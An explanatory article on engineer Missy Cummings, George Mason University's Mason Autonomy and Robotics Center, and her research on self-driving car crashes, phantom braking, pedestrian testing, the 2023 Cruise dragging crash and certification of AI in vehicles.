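# Missy Cummings, the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center and AI safety education

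## Missy Cummings and the center at George Mason University

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer who studies how people work with automated machines and how that can go wrong. She is a professor at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia, and directs its Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center (MARC). She previously flew fighter jets for the US Navy, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Duke University, and advised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety and collects reports of automated-vehicle crashes. Much of her recent work concerns partly and fully self-driving cars. She wants their designers to learn from the mistakes made in aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the flying.

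### From the cockpit to systems engineering

Cummings graduated from the US Naval Academy with a mathematics degree in 1988 and served as a naval officer and pilot from that year until 1999, according to George Mason University. In *Missy Cummings* (2023), a George Mason podcast interview with the university's president, Gregory Washington, she recalled becoming a full jet pilot in 1990. She was first posted to the Philippines, where she flew the A-4 and played the enemy in practice fights. Women were not yet allowed to fly in combat, so she trained men who were about to do so. After the government repealed that policy in 1993, she was among the first women to fly the Navy's F/A-18 Hornet.

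In the A-4, Cummings had direct control of the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged flaps that roll an aircraft. The F-18 is fly-by-wire, meaning the stick sends a signal to a computer, which moves the surfaces. During a launch from an aircraft carrier, F-18 pilots had to show the deck crew that they weren't touching anything. A pilot who grabbed the stick could set off oscillations, in which each late correction makes the next swing larger, and Cummings says that many people died this way. She found the hands-off launch unnerving, and it first made her wonder about leaving for a university.

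In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings said there was an average of one death a month during the three years she flew F-18s. She attributed all of those deaths to problems between human and machine, with pilots unsure whether they or the computer had control. She gave a similar account in Northern Virginia Magazine's *Missy Cummings Takes AI to New Heights at George Mason University* (2023), and both accounts rest on her recollection. The accident graph that Physics Today prints beside the interview shows short-term rises in the 1980s and 1990s, but it covers only aircraft certified to carry six or more people, which excludes the F-18 with its one or two seats.

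Cummings describes this period as the first time aviation put a lot of software into a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a jet's flight controls.

Accidents of this kind can happen without anything breaking. Cummings tells of a young pilot she calls Spider, who began a mock dogfight with his commanding officer while returning from a live mission. He forgot to switch his weapons to simulation. When he got into position, his display flashed "shoot" in enormous letters. He pulled the trigger, and a real heat-seeking missile chased the other jet, running out of energy just short of its tailpipe. The display had worked as its designers intended. By her account, the military then began to ask whether such compelling cues make pilots react before they think.

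Cummings did not come to oppose automation. She told Washington in the George Mason University podcast that computers land aircraft better than exhausted pilots do at three in the morning, and that carriers have far fewer accidents as a result. She also said she would fly in an aircraft her students had programmed but would never get into a self-driving car they had programmed.

Cummings earned a master's degree in space systems engineering in 1994. In 2004 she earned a doctorate at the University of Virginia in systems engineering, which covers the design of whole systems, including their human users. She worked on drones at MIT, then turned to cars and AI at Duke, where she built up the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory. She has spent about a decade on computational models that predict when a person will have too much or too little to do, based on the information reaching them, what they can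 handle and what the task demands.

Pilots had too much to attend to when their Airbus lost an engine on its way from Singapore to Sydney in 2010 and uncoordinated alarms bombarded them. To study people with too little to do, Cummings's group put them in a driving simulator for four hours and measured their brain activity. It dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving themselves. This is a problem for any carmaker whose design depends on a person stepping in at the right moment.

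### NHTSA and the dispute over her appointment

In October 2021, news broke that NHTSA had chosen Cummings as its senior safety adviser. The agency was already investigating crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a form of driver assistance. Driver assistance features steer, brake or warn while a person in the car remains responsible for driving. Cummings objects to what she classes as convenience features, such as Autopilot, which control speed and steering for long stretches. She distinguishes them from safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which stay in the background until needed.

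A self-driving car, by contrast, runs without a driver inside it. Waymo, for example, sells rides in such cars, called robotaxis. They still rely on remote operators, who advise or direct a car when it cannot resolve a situation, and for that reason Cummings says that no car today is truly self-driving. She told Physics Today that during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted and gridlocked the city while they waited for responses from remote operators. Despite its name, the "Full Self-Driving" option that Tesla sold in 2021 was driver assistance.

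Tesla's supporters objected to the appointment partly on financial grounds. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish supplier of driver-assistance technology, including lidar, a laser sensor that maps a car's surroundings. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary. Hetzner (2021), in *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt against Biden's …*, pointed out that Veoneer's annual report listed Tesla as a possible competitor in autonomous driving, so the conflict of interest needed to be addressed.

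They also called her biased. Musk wrote that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla" and gave no explanation. Her critics could point to a tweet from March 2020, which Bloomberg News' *Tesla Concerned About NHTSA's Safety Pick* (2021) reprinted. In it, she mocked the idea that Tesla would have a viable robotaxi service that year and said that her lab's controlled experiments showed Autopilot was nowhere near ready. Her forecast was right, as Tesla launched no such service in 2020.

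More than 28,000 people signed a petition for a review of the appointment, according to McFarland in *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated,' says head …*. Cummings received death threats. She deleted her Twitter account after Twitter declined to remove an impersonator. Musk, who had 61 million followers, had replied to the impersonator. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, called the campaign a calculated attempt to distract from safety. Homendy was not a neutral party, since she had just written to Tesla to complain that it had not acted on her agency's recommendations about Autopilot.

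Cummings replied to Musk that she would be happy to sit down and talk, but he did not respond on Twitter. She left Veoneer's board effective November 1, 2021, according to the company's announcement, *Resignation of Mary Louise Cummings from the Board of Directors* (2021). She sold her shares in the company before she started at the agency. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that she took the job despite threats to her physical safety, and she cited her doctorate and 20 years of designing and testing unmanned systems as her qualifications.

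NHTSA then also ordered her to recuse herself from matters relating to Tesla. The Wall Street Journal reported the order and a Department of Transportation spokesperson confirmed it, according to *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary "Missy" Cummings ordered to recuse herself from …* on Drive Tesla Canada, a site for Tesla enthusiasts. Her resignation from Veoneer had dealt with the financial objection but not with her earlier public criticism, which a recusal helps address. The scope of the recusal is unclear because Drive Tesla Canada doesn't give its terms, and Cummings said in the 2023 podcast that she had spent about a year at the agency reading reports of crashes under automation from every make of car, including Teslas.

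She answered the charge of bias most fully in the same conversation with Washington, who owns a Tesla and Tesla stock. "I am not anti-Tesla," she told him, adding that she hates bad technology. She praised the strength of the cars in a crash and the company's practice of selling them without dealers. She said she objects to any driver-assistance system that lets people take their hands off the wheel, and she named Ford and General Motors alongside Tesla. She thinks some of the anger came from men who disliked hearing a woman assert an opinion that was bad for their share price. She may well be right, but whether her analysis of the crashes is sound doesn't depend on her motives or theirs.

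### The Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center

Cummings spent about 15 months at NHTSA. George Mason University announced her hiring on January 3, 2023, in *Mason's youth and innovation attract world-class AI and robotics researcher* (2023). She received an endowed chair, a faculty appointment in three departments (computer science, mechanical engineering, and electrical and computer engineering), and the directorship of the center then called the Center for Robotics, Autonomous Systems, and Translational AI. By June 2023, the university was calling her the director of the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center.

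In the announcement, Cummings said she was coming to George Mason because of "a genuine technical illiteracy problem" about AI. She had seen it first on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and again at the Department of Transportation. Nobody had taught officials the limits of the systems they were buying and regulating. She wanted to build a program to teach them, and thought older universities would resist the idea. The Responsible AI certificate at George Mason grew out of the same concern.

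MARC formally opened in April 2024 in Research Hall on the Fairfax campus. Cummings, her co-director Jesse Kirkpatrick, and Washington cut the ribbon while a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot held one end, according to George Mason University's *Mason's new MARC focuses on autonomy, robotics, and responsible AI* (2024). The center includes laboratory space, offices and a student lounge.

The Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center draws on computer science, electrical, mechanical and systems engineering, psychology, philosophy and policy. It states three areas of work:

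- **Innovative design:** creating new autonomous and robotic systems.
- **Validating and verifying:** finding ways to make sure that systems containing AI are safe. In engineering, to verify a system is to check that it meets its specification, and to validate it is to check that it does what its users need.
- **Responsible deployment:** assessing the social as well as the technical side of putting such systems to use.

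MARC has more than 50 faculty members, whose interests range from satellite antennas to infrastructure finance. Much of the work that appears under its name is not Cummings's, so the center is better thought of as a meeting point for researchers than as her laboratory.

One example is the off-road test bed described in George Mason University's *Resilient robots in rough terrain* (2025). Xuesu Xiao, a computer scientist, built it in Fuse, a university building in Arlington. It has about 700 square feet of artificial plants and more than seven tons of rock, where one-tenth-scale vehicles learn to cross ground that could trap them or roll them over. MARC features the test bed on its home page, but *Verti-Arena*, the technical description by Chen, Datar and colleagues (2025), does not list Cummings among its nine authors.

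Despite its name, the Verti-Arena is for ground vehicles. Aerial robots have a separate two-story aviary of 1,649 square feet. The aviary is inside MARC's premises in Research Hall, so it is the facility most clearly tied to the center. At the opening, students filled it with autonomous blimps they had designed for a contest to push a ball into a hanging target.

The Army-funded work on robot teams is less closely tied to the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center (MARC). In February 2025 Xiao and three colleagues, Gregory Stein, Xuan Wang and Daigo Shishika, won $1.7 million from the Army Research Lab to develop algorithms for groups of robots crossing territory they do not control. George Mason University's *Multidisciplinary team pioneers AI algorithms for robot navigation* (2025) mentions neither MARC nor Cummings. MARC's website does carry news of all four researchers, and it lists the Army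 Research Lab among the center's sponsors.

### Her own research and the problem of testing

Cummings's own work is mostly validating and verifying. She analyzes crash records, tests cars on a track against an inflatable pedestrian, and does hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm and the points where someone could stop it. She told Washington that she had not done dedicated military drone work for a long time. In one of her more recent drone projects, funded by the National Science Foundation, she studied how prisons can defend against drones that drop contraband into their yards.

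AI is hard to test partly because it can be nondeterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it picks each word partly by chance. Cummings told Physics Today that neural networks, the kind of software behind both chatbots and automated driving, are nondeterministic by design. That is slightly imprecise, since many trained networks return the same result if they receive exactly the same numbers. But testers face much the same difficulty on the road, because a camera never records a scene the same way twice and a slight change in the light can alter what the software detects. A car that stops for a pedestrian once may not stop the next time, so testers have to repeat each run many times.

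The first lesson from self-driving cars in *Deploying AI*, Cummings's slides for a workshop on drones, is that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. Such an error can become a latent failure, a fault that people introduce during design, coding or training and that stays hidden until conditions expose it. For example, programmers might tell a car to ignore stationary objects near the road so that it won't brake for signs. The car could drive for months without trouble, then fail to brake for a fire engine parked across its lane because of a mistake made before it left the factory.

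Both problems affect certification, a formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets set safety requirements for a stated use. A new type of airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a regulator has made such a finding. The finding covers only the stated use, so approval to land automatically at a runway with the right equipment does not cover a runway without it. Cummings would like something comparable for AI in vehicles, but a regulator would have to decide how much a successful test proves about a system that may behave differently the next time.

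## What crash records and controlled tests show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated vehicles on public roads to report each crash and describe it in writing. In a 2024 study, Cummings and B. Bauchwitz used these reports to examine why self-driving cars crash in California. Their data covered more than 200 crashes from December 2021 to November 2023, according to the trucking magazine Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). The cars belonged to Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and General Motors' Cruise, which stopped running driverless cars in October 2023.

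Cummings and Bauchwitz first compared crash rates. Human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than interstates, while rideshare drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft had nearly 1,400. Waymo had about 1,000, Cruise as many as 3,000, and Zoox as many as 4,000. But the self-driving companies had driven so few miles that the differences were not statistically significant, so Cummings looked at what was causing the crashes.

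### Four kinds of crash

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) sorts the crashes into four categories. She labels the data as from 2023, so the percentages may cover only part of the longer period.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car braked hard, apparently for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind |
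| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another road user did something unusual and the car failed to adapt |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car failed to sense something, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sensed the scene correctly but chose a bad path, for example around a bicycle |

Cummings says that designers had anticipated only the two smallest categories. Missed detections happen even in cars with lidar, which has trouble with long, thin objects and cannot measure water depth. She cites a more recent planning mistake in which Waymo's cars repeatedly drove around stopped school buses, which led to a recall of the whole fleet in late 2025.

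In the second-largest category, the main cause was usually a bad decision by a person, such as running a red light. Cummings and Bauchwitz still fault the self-driving cars in a substantial number of these cases for not driving defensively. Some hit a car backing out of a driveway after detecting it, without slowing or honking. Others hit doors that people had just opened into traffic. Cummings also puts the 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in this category. She thinks the software predicts what people usually do and copes badly when they do something else. Because the category includes both other people's errors and the car's own, the 33% doesn't measure how often the self-driving car was to blame.

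### Rear-end crashes and phantom braking

Cummings argues that when a self-driving car is hit from behind, it is often at fault because of phantom braking, in which it brakes suddenly with no real obstacle ahead. The self-driving companies blamed the driver behind, as people usually do in rear-end crashes. Cummings calls the false detection that triggers the braking a hallucination, the word people also use for a chatbot's invented facts. She says nobody knows the cause, though it could be shadows or low sun washing out the sensors.

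In March 2025, Land Line reported that NHTSA was investigating Zoox cars that had "unexpectedly braked suddenly" and caused rear-end collisions. But a car can also get hit from behind while waiting at a red light or braking for a real pedestrian. Cummings gives the same figure, 50%, for crashes she labels as only "possible" false detection and for crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, so she seems to have inferred the cause from the type of collision.

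*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) provides a check on that inference. A team at NHTSA reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and recorded what each automated vehicle was doing beforehand. Of the driverless cars hit from behind, 78% had stopped, 13% were moving at a lower constant speed, and only 9% were slowing down. The recorded reasons include red lights, stop signs and traffic jams.

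Only about two dozen cars were slowing down, and those look most like cases of phantom braking. The real number of cases could be higher, since a car that braked to a halt for no reason and was hit a second later would count as stopped. Even so, phantom braking is unlikely to explain nearly all of the rear-end crashes.

Goodall (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, using California reports from 2014 to early 2020. He compared them with data from cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 ordinary drivers, so the human rate also included minor bumps. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human drivers. Part of the gap came from where the companies tested, because the human rate rose to 7.6 in business and industrial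 districts.

Goodall then separated moving cars from stopped ones. When moving, the automated cars' crash rate was not significantly higher than that of people driving in similar places. When stopped, their rate was 8.9 per million miles, compared with 1.8 for people in business and industrial districts. He concluded that where and when the cars stop is a more plausible cause than how hard they brake. For example, a car that stops completely before turning right on red may surprise a driver who expected it to roll through. That would still be a problem with the automated car's behavior, but it would not involve a hallucination.

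The two biggest companies differed sharply, however. Waymo's cars had stopped in 37 of their 47 rear-end crashes, but Cruise's in only 20 of 67. Phantom braking could therefore account for a larger share of the crashes in Cummings's sample, which included Cruise, than in a sample of Waymo's cars alone.

### Crash rates and crash shares

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund, published a study that is much more favorable to Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to account for a difference between the crashes that companies report and those that people report. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. People leave about half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less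 often than people* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, including those they marked "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver inside. Waymo was the only company they could compare with human drivers, because the others do not publish enough data on how far their cars drive.

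Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

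The study has weaknesses. What a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgment, and the human figures cover a wider area than Waymo serves. The researchers excluded freeways for both groups but couldn't match the streets exactly.

Cummings gave Waymo a rate of about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, roughly eight times the IIHS rate of 128. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample, including those too minor to report to the police, raises the IIHS rate to about 745. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about which incidents to count.

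Waymo's own results are consistent with the IIHS study. The mileage figures come from Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a company study of 56.7 million miles. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo has since extended its research to more than 220 million miles and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Both Waymo's results and the IIHS study depend on Waymo's count of its own miles.

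None of this contradicts Cummings's finding that half the crashes were hits from behind, because that is a share of crashes and not a rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and another vehicle hits them from behind in 30 of them. Over the same distance, an automated fleet has 32 crashes and is hit from behind in 16. The fleet is hit from behind less often, but those hits make up a larger share of its crashes, 50% against 30%, because it has far fewer crashes of other kinds.

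The IIHS data show the same pattern, if one counts crashes between two vehicles in which the other one hit from behind:

| | All crashes | Hit from behind | Share | Hits from behind per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 900,509 | 96,452 | 11% | 0.43 |
| Driverless Waymo cars | 64 | 13 | 20% | 0.26 |

The comparable share for human drivers is well below the 30% that Cummings uses. She cites Goodall, who reports that 32% of all US crashes are rear-end collisions. That figure includes human drivers in either car, while her 50% counts only crashes with the self-driving car in front. The correct comparison would have shown a larger difference between the two shares than hers does.

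Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, but with only 13 crashes, the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Teoh and colleagues also excluded most minor bumps, which sudden braking in slow traffic tends to cause, so Waymo's cars could still have more of those than human drivers do.

The two studies also cover different fleets and years. Cummings and Bauchwitz combined data from three companies in California, ending in November 2023. The IIHS rates are for Waymo alone in four cities, and 47 of the 64 crashes happened in 2024. Phantom braking may have been common at Cruise and Zoox while Waymo's cars were already crashing less often than human drivers.

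### What the remote operators contribute

Cummings does not accept that such results show AI drives better than a person. She argues that "currently all self-driving is human-assisted driving" because remote operators advise the cars. Some operators may also drive them from a remote cockpit.

This is a fair objection to crediting the software alone. The crash rates don't show how much help the cars received over those 50 million miles, and the federal reports don't distinguish advising a car from steering it remotely. But a pedestrian is just as safe when remote staff help a car avoid them, and Teoh and colleagues found that the whole service, including its remote staff, crashed less often than human drivers did.

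Her objection matters more when a company expands or something goes wrong across a city. During a power outage in San Francisco, for example, Waymo's cars stalled. This kind of failure can leave the crash rate unchanged, because a stationary car may hit nobody. Cummings told Physics Today that her research on the dispatch staff who support self-driving cars found that the division of tasks is important. Dividing tasks well is hard because a team that is comfortably busy on an ordinary day may be far too small when many cars need help at once, as in the outage.

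### Testing cars with dummy pedestrians

Crash records reveal little about rare events. Teoh and colleagues counted one police-reportable crash between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. They found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one in 50 million miles. Robotaxi records also don't measure how well driver assistance works in the cars people buy. Researchers can test those cars on a track, putting a dummy pedestrian in front of them as often as they like.

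Cummings recently tested several car models with an inflatable dummy. She told Physics Today in September 2026 that the cars approached it at 40 miles per hour in automatic driving mode, with nobody's hands on the wheel. Her team repeated the test a couple of hundred times and found that one system now on the market "cannot reliably detect a pedestrian". She did not name the system in the interview or give its miss rate. "Cannot reliably" could mean one miss in 50 or one in two, so buyers and regulators can't yet judge from her result how dangerous the system is.

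The motoring organization AAA tested a different kind of driver assistance, automatic emergency braking, for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). After dark, the newest systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time at around 25 miles per hour, according to Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*, and they did worse at higher speeds. High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely, although it seems to help human drivers. This is especially dangerous for roadside assistance workers, who wear it for protection.

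AAA's results make Cummings's distinction between safety features and convenience features less clear, because the safety features also miss pedestrians at night. The consequences differ, though, because emergency braking only backs up a person who is already driving. When a hands-free system misses a pedestrian, the driver may not be ready to act.

Engineers also face a trade-off between missed pedestrians and phantom braking. If they make a car brake on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer people but brake for more shadows. A test that counts only missed dummies would give a perfect score to a car that brakes for everything, so testers also need to include runs on an empty road and count the false alarms.

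Outside testers can do this kind of work without the manufacturer's help. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over safely. The platforms adjusted their movements to the approaching Tesla to set up each test as planned. The testers attached only a GPS receiver to the Tesla and sent it no information. The Tesla traveled at 20 miles per hour, half the speed in Cummings's test.

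### Whether the driver can step in

With driver assistance, a person is supposed to catch what the car misses. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal crashes in which that failed. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es running Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds.

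Cummings's four-hour simulator study suggests why drivers may be poor at this. Her participants' attention seemed to fade even though they were steering, and someone who only watches the car drive has even less to do. But lower brain activity is an indirect measure of attention, and it doesn't show how much later a driver would brake or whether an alert would bring their attention back in time.

Cummings and Bauchwitz had already studied takeover alerts, which tell the driver to take control, in cars with driver assistance. In a 2022 paper, they reported that differences between individual cars accounted for most of the variation in these alerts. They published a field study of driver alerting in 2023, which Cummings now cites for the idea that low sun could contribute to false detections. The two papers give testers reason to vary the car and the time of day, as well as to repeat each run.

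### How much 200 runs can prove

Repeating a test narrows the range of plausible miss rates. Suppose a car detects the dummy in all 200 of its runs, and the result of one run does not affect another. If the car's true miss rate is p, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. With 95% confidence, then, the car misses at most about 1.5% of the time, or one pedestrian in 67.

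The limit is much lower after 200 clean runs than after ten, when it would be 26%. To bring it down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a miss. Dividing the 200 runs among four car models weakens the result for each, because 50 clean runs lower the limit only to 5.8%.

It takes far fewer runs to show that a car is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. If it misses 20 times in 200, its true miss rate is probably between 6% and 15%, which is too high for a system that drives at 40 miles per hour. So a couple of hundred runs can be enough to support the kind of negative finding Cummings reports.

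These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. Two hundred runs on one sunny afternoon with the same car and dummy may amount to far fewer independent trials, because any quirk of the light or the camera could affect every run. Even a perfect score in daylight would not show how often the car fails to detect someone at night.

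## From test results to certification

To certify a car, a regulator has to decide which conditions to test it in, what it must do in each, and who is answerable when it fails. Cummings uses hazard analysis to work toward those decisions. The title of her paper *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025) pairs hazards with cases in which a system does harm and no person or organization clearly answers for it.

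### Holes in the defenses

In *Are we there yet?*, a set of slides on the hazards of self-driving, Cummings treats safety as a property of the whole system and names an "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model". In the original Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason devised to explain accidents in complex organizations, each defense is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Embedded AI is AI built into a larger machine, such as a self-driving car. The slices for such a car would include the software and the people who design, test and supervise it.

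Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, says designers and testers must allow for human behavior, the AI's blind spots and the environment. A single crash can involve all three. For example, low sun might cause a false detection that makes the car brake when the driver behind is following too closely to stop. An engineer can turn that crash into a requirement, such as completing a set number of runs into low sun on an empty road without braking.

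Adding slices helps most when they fail independently. If each of four defenses misses one hazard in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one hazard in 10,000 gets past them all. If the same flaw weakens all four, close to one in ten could get through. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticizes the Swiss cheese model as an older model that assumes failure is random. Cummings's emphasis on latent failures answers part of this criticism, because a coding error is present in every car that runs the code and recurs under the same conditions. The paper also argues that engineers should remove a hazard from the design where they can, rather than guard against it.

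### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived and spent almost a year in the hospital.

Cummings and colleagues published a root cause analysis of the crash in 2024, and she discussed the crash again in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). Published accounts suggest that at least five defenses failed. The breakdown below follows those accounts and does not use Cummings's labels.

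| Defense | The hole in it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive driving | The car did not slow down or honk before the crash | Cruise's software engineers |
| Response to the impact | The car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was | Cruise's engineers and testers |
| Operating rules | The car could move again without a person's approval | Cruise's managers |
| Remote staff | They had no means of stopping the car | Cruise, which equipped them |
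| Public oversight | No rules covered remote operation | State and federal regulators |

According to Cummings, the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds before the woman was hit, and then sped up. But Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that limits in the programming kept the car from recognizing that the other vehicle was about to hit her. If Cummings is right, engineers need to change how the software acts on its predictions; if Koopman is right, they have to improve the predictions first.

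What happened after the impact is less disputed. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's parent company, General Motors, found that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. According to Carrier Management (2024), these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that pulling over was itself a safety feature, meant to get a car out of traffic after a problem.

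Driving software normally tracks objects from one moment to the next, so Cummings's explanation that the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory is too broad. In this case, the software lost track of her. But the car's data were enough to indicate where she might be, since its camera had detected a pedestrian just before its accelerometers registered a collision. This could lead directly to a requirement that, after hitting a person it can no longer detect, a car must operate as if the person may be underneath it.

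The remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. On the Center for Auto Safety's podcast in 2025, Cummings said they lacked the technology to intervene and that their connection was patchy and slow. She noted that robots normally have a big red button that lets a supervisor stop them. A button might not have helped here, since even at a walking pace of three miles per hour a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds. Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This is more promising because it would prevent the dragging without relying on anyone to react quickly.

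Cruise's managers then made matters worse. Their crisis team did not realize until early the next morning that the car had dragged the woman, although the remote staff already seemed to know. The company also failed to volunteer this information to regulators. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

### The risk chart

Not every product needs so many defenses. In her 2026 paper, Cummings plots uses of AI on a chart where non-determinism increases from left to right and the harm a failure can do increases from bottom to top. Colors mark the risk to people as negligible, moderate or significant.

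Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom because their mistakes hurt nobody, whether they follow a fixed pattern or wander unpredictably. Self-driving cars are near the top right because they rely on neural networks and can kill people. Weapons controlled by generative AI are just above them in the corner. Cummings also puts medical transcription by large language models in the zone of significant risk, since an invented phrase in a patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment.

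The positions are her judgments, and the chart has no numerical scale. The deterministic systems on the left side can still be dangerous. A car with a coding error, for example, might ignore a parked fire engine every time. Determinism makes such a fault easier to reproduce and correct, but no less dangerous. The chart is more useful as a guide to how much testing a regulator should demand than as a measure of safety.

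### Approval before use

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without NHTSA's approval. If a defect appears later, the usual remedy is a recall, as happened after Waymo's cars kept driving around stopped school buses. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. European regulators also approve types of car before companies can sell them.

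Cummings considers self-certification inadequate for any safety-critical system that contains AI. On the podcast, she proposed a two-stage test as a bare minimum. Examiners would first show a car's vision software a series of images, which it would have to classify correctly with high probability. If it passed, they would test how well the car recognizes objects while moving.

This test would catch some missed detections, and some false ones if the examiners included images of empty roads. But it would do little about unexpected actions by others, which account for a third of the crashes in her data. The Cruise car could have recognized every pedestrian in a set of photographs and still dragged the woman, so a fuller test would also have to cover what the car does after something goes wrong.

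Setting a pass mark is also difficult. California requires self-driving cars to be "safe enough", and Cummings, who sometimes does paid work for the state, said that nobody knows what that means. She thinks the definition has to change as new failures emerge. For example, the lack of a stop button became an obvious defect only after remote staff could not stop a car.

She also said that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles before anyone could properly compare it with human drivers. That is reasonable for fatal crashes, which are very rare, but comparing ordinary crashes takes much less driving. Waymo's research now covers more than 220 million miles, close to her threshold. No new manufacturer could meet that threshold before putting cars on the road, so approval before use would have to rest on other evidence.

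Aircraft certification is also an imperfect model because driving software changes so often. Cummings complained that companies answer each problem by announcing that an update has fixed it, before lawmakers can respond. A regulator who approved a car in January would need to know whether the approval still held after an update in March. Repeating the whole process after each update would be slow and could delay a repair that prevents crashes. Regulators could instead repeat only the tests that an update might affect, but they would need staff who can identify those tests. Cummings said NHTSA and the Department of Defense have both admitted that they lack people with the right skills.

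### Simulation and the road

Developers can run far more tests in simulation than on a track. Cummings accepts simulation as one tool but argues that it is not enough on its own to successfully deploy an AI system that learns from data. Her main evidence is that the two largest of her four crash categories, false detections and unexpected actions by others, emerged as major problems only once the cars were on public roads.

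A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If they don't know which shadows make a car brake, they can't be sure of including them. The simulated camera may also differ from the real one in ways that affect a neural network but that a person wouldn't notice. A latent failure can therefore go undetected through millions of simulated miles.

Waymo combines simulation with driving on real roads. In a talk at the Embedded Vision Summit, Chen Wu of Waymo described three parts of the company's approach: a "Driver" that operates in the real world, a "Simulator" that generates and replays varied conditions, and a "Critic" that measures performance against safety requirements. This combination makes sense because demonstrating a very low miss rate takes thousands of clean runs, which are slow on a track but easy on a computer. Engineers can also replay a crash like Cruise's with small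 changes in speed or position, without endangering anyone.

Deploying cars in stages is supposed to limit the harm from whatever simulation misses. Developers usually start with a safety driver on board, then remove the driver in a small area and expand as the cars' record improves. They monitor crashes and add what they learn to the simulator. But this makes pedestrians part of the test without their consent. Koopman writes that keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, so Cruise may have removed its safety drivers too soon.

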